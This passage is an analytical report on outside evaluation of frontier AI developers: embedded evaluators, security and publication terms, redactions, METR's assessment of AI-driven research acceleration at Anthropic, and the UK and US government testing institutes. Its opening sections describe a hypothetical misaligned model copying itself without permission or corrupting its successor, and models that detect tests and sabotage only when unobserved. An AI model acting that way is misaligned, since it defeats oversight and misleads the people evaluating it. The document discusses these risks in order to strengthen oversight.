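The same model can pose different risks depending on how it is deployed. A chatbot with filters and no access to other software has few ways to do harm. Inside the company that developed it, the same model might work as an agent that can edit the code used to train its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of the risks there: a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or try to corrupt the next model.

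The timing of access also matters. Until recently, outside reviewers often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but it is hard to see how a pre-release test could prevent harm that has already happened.

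Some models can also recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. Suppose the model that sabotages one task in 100 recognizes four tests in five and behaves well in those. It then sabotages only one test in 500, and a reviewer with 300 runs has about a 55% chance of seeing no sabotage, up from 5%. If the model recognizes every test, extra runs will not reveal the sabotage.

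Good behavior in a test is weak evidence because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Bad behavior is more informative, especially if the model detected such signs. Logs of real work inside the company help reviewers judge good behavior, because that work contains fewer signs of a test, but a reviewer who can examine only the finished product will not have these logs.

### Security objections and secure access

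Developers have some good reasons to be careful about deeper access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set them out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, and their workshops included people from frontier developers. Google supported the project.

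The most serious fears are that someone could steal a model's weights, learn enough about its training to build an equivalent, or tamper with it. More mundane risks include a careless leak, a stolen password, or an account that stays open after the review ends. At least one serious leak has happened after a developer shared a model with outsiders. In 2023 Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers, and the model's weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

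Hurel and colleagues rate each kind of access against each threat as low, medium or high risk. They rate permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous, and ordinary queries and evaluation results as the least. Even queries carry some risk, since a competitor can train its own model on the answers. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and several of the real cases they cite did not involve evaluators, so the paper makes a better case for precautions than for refusing access.

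Brundage and colleagues add some legal and commercial worries. Privacy law can prevent a company from sharing certain data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some technical information. An auditor that works for several developers might also carry secrets from one to another.

The RUSI paper proposes three types of precaution:

- Technical controls include hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically, and computing environments from which nobody can export files.
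- Procedural controls include screening evaluators' staff, training them in security, and logging their sessions.
- Contractual controls require evaluators to destroy data afterward and to report any breach.

Reviewers can also work in the developer's offices on its own devices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among its protocols. This makes theft harder, but it can also let the developer watch the review. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent developers from observing or influencing the tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train its next model to pass. Session logs can reveal those questions, so someone other than the developer's model-training staff should hold the logs.

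A secure enclave, a protected area of computer hardware, might eventually keep both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets. MINT Research explains that it is not enough by itself, because an enclave normally protects one user from the company that owns the machine, whereas a developer and an evaluator sharing a machine need protection from each other. They could agree to run open-source code that both can inspect, but this doesn't work if the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading it are both secret. Brundage and colleagues report trials of enclaves involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production use.

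None of these precautions protects a developer from an embarrassing finding. If a reviewer accepts them all and the developer still refuses access, security is a less convincing reason for the refusal. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as auditors do in other fields.

### The open letter of September 2026

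In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier developers endorsed embedded evaluators, and more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations responded with an open letter about the terms. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, AVERI and Transluce. They call on all frontier developers to meet at least five conditions:

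1. Evaluators are independent and keep editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and their pay does not depend on their findings.
2. Each developer embeds several organizations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Any redactions have a narrow purpose and a time limit.
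4. Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including the systems, data, tools and offices that senior staff use for similar risk assessments. They can also talk to relevant staff one-on-one. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

These terms are demanding, and Accenture would probably fail the independence condition because of its other business with Anthropic. The signatories also say that embedded evaluation should add to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not replace them.

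Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are independent, citing Page Hedley, who signed the letter as head of Guidelight AI Standards and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman also compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for a regulator, while embedded evaluators need the developer's permission unless a law gives them a right of access.

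OpenAI's program, announced on 16 November, gives an early indication of how much access developers will grant. It includes Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which fits the call for several organizations. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. METR's access at Anthropic appears to come closer to that standard. OpenAI has at least agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should learn something about what Apollo's team could not see.

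## Agreeing what may be published

OpenAI's consent matters because reviewers usually promise confidentiality before they see anything. The terms affect what the public can read and what it can conclude when a reviewer publishes nothing.

### From silence to free publication

A developer can offer roughly five kinds of terms, listed here from the most restrictive to the least.

| Terms | What the developer can do | What a published report tells a reader |
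|---|---|---|
| Full nondisclosure agreement | Forbid the reviewer to reveal anything it learns, sometimes including that a review took place | The developer chose to let these findings out |
| Publication veto | Stop a report from appearing | The developer preferred publication to the trouble of blocking it |
| Redaction right | Remove non-public facts but leave the conclusion | The reviewer reached this conclusion, perhaps on evidence the reader cannot see |
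| Accuracy check | Read a draft and point out errors, which the reviewer can decline to change | The reviewer holds this view after hearing the developer's objections |
| Notice only | Read the report shortly before everyone else does | The reviewer holds this view, possibly with mistakes that the developer could have corrected |

Under a full nondisclosure agreement, the lack of a report tells a reader almost nothing, because the review may have gone well, gone badly or never happened. Under a veto, it is somewhat bad news if the reviewer had announced the review in advance, since a developer has more reason to block criticism than praise. Under the other terms the developer cannot block a report, so a missing one more likely means that the reviewer is still working or found little worth publishing. (The developer may still be able to end the reviewer's access, which has much the same effect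 as a veto.)

Real contracts combine these terms. Nearly every reviewer of private evidence signs some kind of nondisclosure agreement, and the looser terms are exceptions to it.

### The first pilots and OpenAI's contracts

METR, then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude before the companies released them in March 2023. It said afterward that it had no right to disclose its findings. OpenAI described some of the tests in GPT-4's system card, but the public learned only what OpenAI decided to include.

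More than two years later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) made some of the company's terms public. Outside assessors sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, another evaluator, have all published work after such a review.

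The contract excerpts that OpenAI printed alongside this explanation are stricter than the explanation suggests. They require OpenAI's written approval before any publication and do not limit its grounds for refusal to confidentiality or accuracy, so the written terms give OpenAI a veto over publication.

The excerpts also define confidential information very broadly, to include the outputs of any unreleased model and anything the reviewer creates or discovers by using one. If a tester discovers that an unreleased model lies under pressure, that discovery is OpenAI's confidential information. The restriction depends on whether the model is public when the tester wants to publish, so a finding becomes easier to publish after the model's release. Findings about a model that OpenAI keeps for internal use remain confidential, although the public has no other way to learn about such a model.

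Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential, so a reviewer would need OpenAI's agreement even to explain why it was saying so little. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the excerpts, because readers would otherwise have had to guess at the terms. Under one of them, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then most findings about a model would be mainly of historical interest.

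### A veto that Anthropic did not use

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, who are METR staff, disclosed in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026) that Anthropic had the right to veto their work and to redact any part of it. They added that Anthropic redacted nothing, that they changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing the text, and that its feedback led only to small changes in wording and method.

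This disclosure rules out the crudest kind of interference, in which a company sends back a draft and the reviewers change their verdict. The reviewers may still have written more cautiously from the start because they knew about the veto, and they might find it hard to tell whether they did. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the company would use a veto over a deeper and more damaging assessment.

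METR's May *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which criticized Anthropic's February Risk Report, is somewhat better evidence. Whatever rights Anthropic had over the review, it did not stop METR from publishing the criticism.

A developer's veto can mislead the public even if every published report is honest. Suppose reviewers write ten reports on a developer, six favorable and four critical, and the developer blocks half of the critical ones. The public then sees six favorable reports and two critical ones, so 75% are favorable instead of 60%. To detect this, a reader would need a list of all the reviews that had started, because no single report would reveal it.

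### Redactions and redaction statements

When a developer has the right to redact a review, the reviewer can still state its conclusion, but the developer can weaken it considerably by removing the reasons for it. If the reviewer can say only that the risk is low because of tests it cannot describe, readers have to trust the reviewer. They therefore need a redaction statement, a public note in which the reviewer says what the developer was allowed to remove, whether it removed anything, and whether the conclusions depend on the removed material.

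Developers also redact their own reports, and a reviewer who has read the full version can tell the public whether the redactions are fair. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare them.

Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted version of its report for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. The review summarizes the redactions in the public version alongside the company's argument, which gives readers some idea of what was left out.

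### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained looser terms for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It first wrote a private report for each participating company. Each company then approved the non-public facts about itself that METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, explicitly as a notice, and made minor edits in response to correct details or add information. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit some reports for approval.

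The companies could still keep bad news out, partly because of the order of these steps. A company could drop out silently until it approved the use of its information, and by then it had presumably read METR's private report about it. If that report was alarming, the company could leave, which gave it something much like a veto over its own part of the published report. All four named participants stayed, but a fifth may have dropped out.

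Companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only where it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this was a subjective judgment and that the public version omits, without noting the cuts, some interesting details that supported its main claims. If the report mentions no redactions, a reader can therefore infer only that METR thought nothing highly relevant to its conclusions about risk was removed.

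METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Embedded evaluation made publication terms more important, because evaluators working inside a company learn far more of what the company would like to keep private. In September 2026, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

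Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), however, cited two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, after they had made their promises, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on. The sources were anonymous, but neither company flatly denied their account in its reply.

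According to Reuters, the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work, which would make it harder for other staff to speak to them frankly. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be a modest restriction on individuals but a severe one on whole organizations, since there are so few evaluation organizations. OpenAI included METR in its November program while METR had a team at Anthropic, so the stricter version does not seem to have been adopted.

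Stan also reports the companies' replies. OpenAI said it did not want to sign off on entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details and that reviewers may disclose that it made substantial cuts. This is looser than the written approval required in its 2025 contracts.

Anthropic said that reviewers it had worked with before decide their own methods and findings and what to publish. That seems inconsistent with its having held a veto over the review METR published a week later. Perhaps Anthropic was describing its practice rather than its contracts. METR had also taken on the review before Anthropic announced new terms, and expected future reviews to have different terms. Still, reviewers can rely more on the freedom to publish if their contract guarantees it.

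Anthropic keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. This exception could be large, because many embedded evaluators will be new to the company, presumably including Accenture. A newcomer may well misunderstand what it sees, but an accuracy check would correct such mistakes without giving Anthropic the power to stop the report.

### When a trade secret is also a safety fact

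Even a company that wants to be open can have trouble separating its secrets from the facts a reviewer needs. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the two can overlap, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

Suppose a developer finds a new architecture (the overall design of a model) that makes a model much more capable by letting it do most of its reasoning in long strings of numbers instead of written text. Competitors would pay a lot just to learn that the idea works, since they could stop spending money on the alternatives. Safety researchers would want to know too, because one way to catch a misbehaving model is to read its written reasoning, and this would catch much less if most of the reasoning were no longer in words.

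The reviewer could report that reading the model's reasoning no longer gives much protection, and say that it is not free to explain why. Readers would then have the most important point, but other researchers could not check it, and a clever competitor might guess the reason anyway. The company could also let the reviewer publish the full explanation later, when rivals have caught up and the secret is worth less. The open letter of September 2026 similarly called for time limits on redactions.

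### The October terms of METR and Anthropic

Under the approach to risk assessment it set out on 14 October 2026, METR has the right to disclose whether a developer used its redaction rights and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. With these two facts, a reader can tell a report that has lost some detail from one that has lost its main evidence.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR's embedded team the next day. It gave up the right to block METR's reports on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions, but only within narrow categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality, and information about model architectures among Anthropic's examples. METR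 may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it finds them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

The right to call a redaction unjustified is probably the most valuable of these terms, because it makes an excessive cut embarrassing for Anthropic even when METR cannot say what was cut. But EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides whether information falls within a category, so METR can object to a bad decision but cannot overturn it. The categories may also be broader than they sound. The one for model architectures would cover the hypothetical case above. Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information when explaining why it could not share everything publicly, and a reviewer often needs both to judge how fast a company's models are improving.

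METR's next reports described a broader right to redact. In its redaction statements of 5 November, METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", and did not mention categories. The statements may have been less precise than the announcement, or METR may have agreed to that work under earlier terms. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

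### What METR's staff may say outside its reports

METR's confidentiality policy largely prevents journalists from learning from its staff what a report leaves out. As METR described it in February 2026, the policy sorts information into six levels, from public to known only within a small internal group. Information about unreleased models, including the name of the developer that provided access, is at the most restricted end. Only the researchers directly involved may know it, and they use a codename such as "playful-panda" even when talking to each other.

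When staff comment on developers, they must rely only on public information and say so. They may make specific points, for example that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model that comes anywhere near doing a certain task. Listeners could easily mistake a guess like this for inside knowledge.

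Staff also have to be careful about denials. If they always said when they had no access to a model, a refusal to answer would reveal that they did. METR therefore lists confirming a lack of access as an easy mistake to make. It also lists forecasting on public prediction markets on subjects staff may have inside knowledge about. New employees practice answering sensitive questions in mock interviews.

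These rules are sensible, and developers would presumably share less without them. But they also forbid METR researchers from hinting in an interview at anything worrying they have seen inside a company. A researcher who sounds relaxed about a company may be relying only on public information, so outsiders should not treat a casual remark, or a refusal to comment, as a clue to what METR has seen.

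## A worked example: METR's 2026 assessment inside Anthropic

Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's formal reports to learn what its staff have seen inside a company. On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. One was an independent assessment of the company as of October 2026. The other reviewed the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

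If a developer's models help build better models, its progress could keep accelerating, leaving less time to check each model before the next one arrives. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR asked whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

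### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their hours equaled those of about two and a half full-time people, or a little over half a year of work for one person. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. As usual, METR took no payment. It did use free tokens from Anthropic, but mostly to analyze data, so the tokens were closer to access than to a subsidy.

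The data covered benchmark scores, headcount, staff use of AI, and training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model). METR's own list, quoted by the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds metrics from the training process and forecasts for a future model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

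Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With those dates, METR could put models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got the chance. It therefore relied on Anthropic's scores for those models and could not repeat the company's tests, which an auditor at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels might do.

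Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so the cancellation is not evidence of a bad result. But it left the public without a number that would help them judge whether safety work was keeping up with capabilities work.

The team member who had been in job talks with Anthropic received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the team member's work.

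### How the benchmark index works

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because good models eventually get nearly everything on it right. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR used Anthropic's version of it, the AECI.

The Epoch method gives each model a capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty number, D. It then looks for the numbers that best fit all the known results, using this formula:

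expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a model's capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D, the expected score is 50%. If a(C − D) rises to 2, the score rises to 88%, but a further rise to 4 adds only ten points. This is why an old benchmark is of little use for measuring a new model. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' results link their tests.

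METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR's estimates under other assumptions ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

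The assumption has so much influence because capability has no natural unit. Someone has to decide whether the step from a hard task to a very hard one is as big as the step from an easy task to a moderate one. Recent models have improved mostly on hard tasks, so stretching the hard end of the scale makes recent progress look faster. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest models the hardest to place on the scale.

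When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR's overall judgment also drew on other evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It limited the claim to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and usually allow a computer to grade the result. Progress on messier work may have been slower.

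### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2, the simplest reading is that AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2, so without AI, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR was much more confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, was not the cause. But it thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI became the main factor later. Anthropic's employees disagreed with each other. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas.

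In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This sounds hard to reconcile with a company that is progressing only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both could be true:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
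2. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute doesn't change, the speed-up in methods is only the square root of the speed-up in labor. Researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten.

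Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The calculation shows that 12 and 2 are compatible, but it is weak evidence for either figure because different assumptions would give a different answer. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's earlier Risk Report, METR had already warned that, based on its previous research, well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

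The present speed-up comes mainly from AI helping people do research. METR understood that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could happen soon.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most valuable but left the highest-level conclusions about risk intact. A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

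The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. The report still includes a chart supporting the benchmark estimate. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for thinking AI now causes most of the acceleration are missing. METR also reported finding no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or compute, holding back Anthropic's progress, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

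METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about what the evidence shows, as well as its honesty in describing it. METR acknowledged that they had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that other AI developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, gave the same reason and said the details were commercially sensitive, but conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

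This argument is reasonable up to a point, since anyone worried that AI development is moving too fast has reason not to publish information that would speed it up. But the same argument would justify withholding almost any informative fact about how Anthropic trains its models, and it also protects the company's lead. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it. It also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, so mild criticism does not necessarily mean approval.

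It is hard to say which headline finding Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its products are improving quickly, but the same news strengthens the case for regulating the company. The finding is therefore less clearly against Anthropic's interest than METR's criticism in May was.

### The factor of two in the August Risk Report

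Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

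The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess. It left out how close the guess was to two and how uncertain the company was, so a reader could easily have imagined a comfortable margin. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more dangerous models. As Cotra summarizes the policy, Anthropic reaches a threshold for dramatic acceleration when two conditions are met. Progress in overall capabilities must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Research automation must also plausibly be the cause, rather than more compute or other inputs.

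METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Both also follow on from METR's May review, in which it accepted that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, but objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

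After reading METR's assessment, Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market debut that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's doubling does not quite settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because METR's baseline is Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If Anthropic was in a slow period before late 2025, as METR thinks possible, progress could have doubled from METR's baseline without doubling from the policy's.

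Anthropic disclosed other bad news in the Risk Report. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a model that it did not plan to release, and an eleven-month period when filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover millions of chats with contractors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for how much alarming information the company had volunteered. Still, only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference over the factor of two.

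### What outsiders can check

The evidence behind METR's main claims varies a good deal in how much of it a reader can examine.

| Claim | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The chart, the choice of trend line and public results for released models | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models |
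| Progress has roughly doubled overall | Whether the claim fits the benchmark trend | How METR weighed the hidden evidence |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Very little | METR's judgment and the frankness of Anthropic's staff |
| No bottleneck is holding back progress | Almost nothing | METR's unpublished analysis |
| The public Risk Report understated the acceleration | The public wording, next to METR's account of the private version | That METR's account is fair |

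At least one reader, dprkay, tried the first row, having an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways, including without trend lines and with public models only. dprkay had expected a large one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more powerful family of models, followed by a moderate acceleration. A jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also matched the data quite well. dprkay accepted that METR had ruled out a jump with no lasting acceleration, but worried that the trend lines on the original chart framed the data too strongly.

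The exercise shows what even a small amount of published evidence can do. Nobody could do the same for the 80% figure.

Outsiders had some idea of the acceleration before November. Anthropic had said publicly that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR employee giving a personal view, combined this figure with standard economic assumptions and inferred that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a system card about six weeks before METR's assessment.

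METR's main contribution was information about the unreleased models. Those models make it much harder to believe that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed, which Mowshowitz writes one could argue from the public models alone. The public also learned that an outside team with access to compute records had ruled out the usual explanation for faster progress, and that Anthropic was less certain about the factor of two in private than in public.

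### How readers responded

Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, bigger than the Hugging Face incident. Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that others were surprised, because the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) noted the wide range of estimates, the missing evidence and the focus on tasks with clear answers, but still considered the central finding significant. Brinsa was more troubled by how little of the evidence the public saw and how late they saw it. If each model helps build the next, a delay in publication leaves less time for anyone to intervene.

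Readers disagree most about what happens next. If faster research produces better models, which speed up research further, the acceleration could compound. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation on this basis leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than before, and thinks it moderately more likely that progress would then explode, though still far from inevitable. Davidson thinks a doubling without a shortage of compute for experiments counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that such a shortage could still slow progress later.

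The material Anthropic removed includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which is directly relevant to this disagreement. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read what METR could not publish.

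## What the UK and US government institutes test and what they publish

The two government institutes that test frontier models, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, get access to a model before release only if its developer agrees. Neither can force a developer to hand over evidence, whereas Congress could force Anthropic to hand over the evidence that METR could not publish. The European Commission, by contrast, has had a legal power to evaluate models since August 2026.

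### Legal basis, money and staff

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department but has no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so it cannot compel developers to provide a model or delay a release. It does have £66 million a year and priority access to public computing programs worth more than £1.5 billion. Its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

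UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and a research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The close ties to developers that critics attack METR for therefore also exist in government, though UK AISI's budget does not depend on a developer's goodwill.

CAISI is smaller and less secure than UK AISI. No law sets out its duties, so an administration can change them without asking Congress, and nobody has a legal duty to act on its findings. Its budget is usually given as $10 million, and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, reported by Transformer and spread over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million. UK AISI still has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

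Other parts of the US government can act against a developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The institute seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

### What developers hand over before release

Britain's arrangements began at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. UK AISI describes its later work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In December 2025 it signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

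UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, sets out what the institute thinks an outside tester needs:

- a "helpful only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, as well as the version it plans to release
- the ability to switch the safeguards on and off, and to train the model further
- conversations with the company staff who know the model best, and the results of their own tests
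- a promise that the company will not log the institute's test questions

This list partly describes what the institute wants, and developers may not have granted all of it every time. The institute also needs enough time. It estimated that a round of automated tests takes one to two weeks including the report, that more careful manual tests take another week or two, and that full expert studies can take several weeks. If a developer hands over a model ten days before launch, the institute can't finish the deepest tests by then, even if the developer agrees to every request.

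UK AISI saves time by designing its tests and drafting the report, including the kinds of headline claims it expects to make, before it receives the model. This also makes it harder for anyone to change what the tests are meant to measure after seeing the results.

CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024. The government has since renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI plan. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson as saying that both partnerships continue under updated memoranda. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for tests before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and staff from other agencies may take part. CAISI said developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed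 safeguards.

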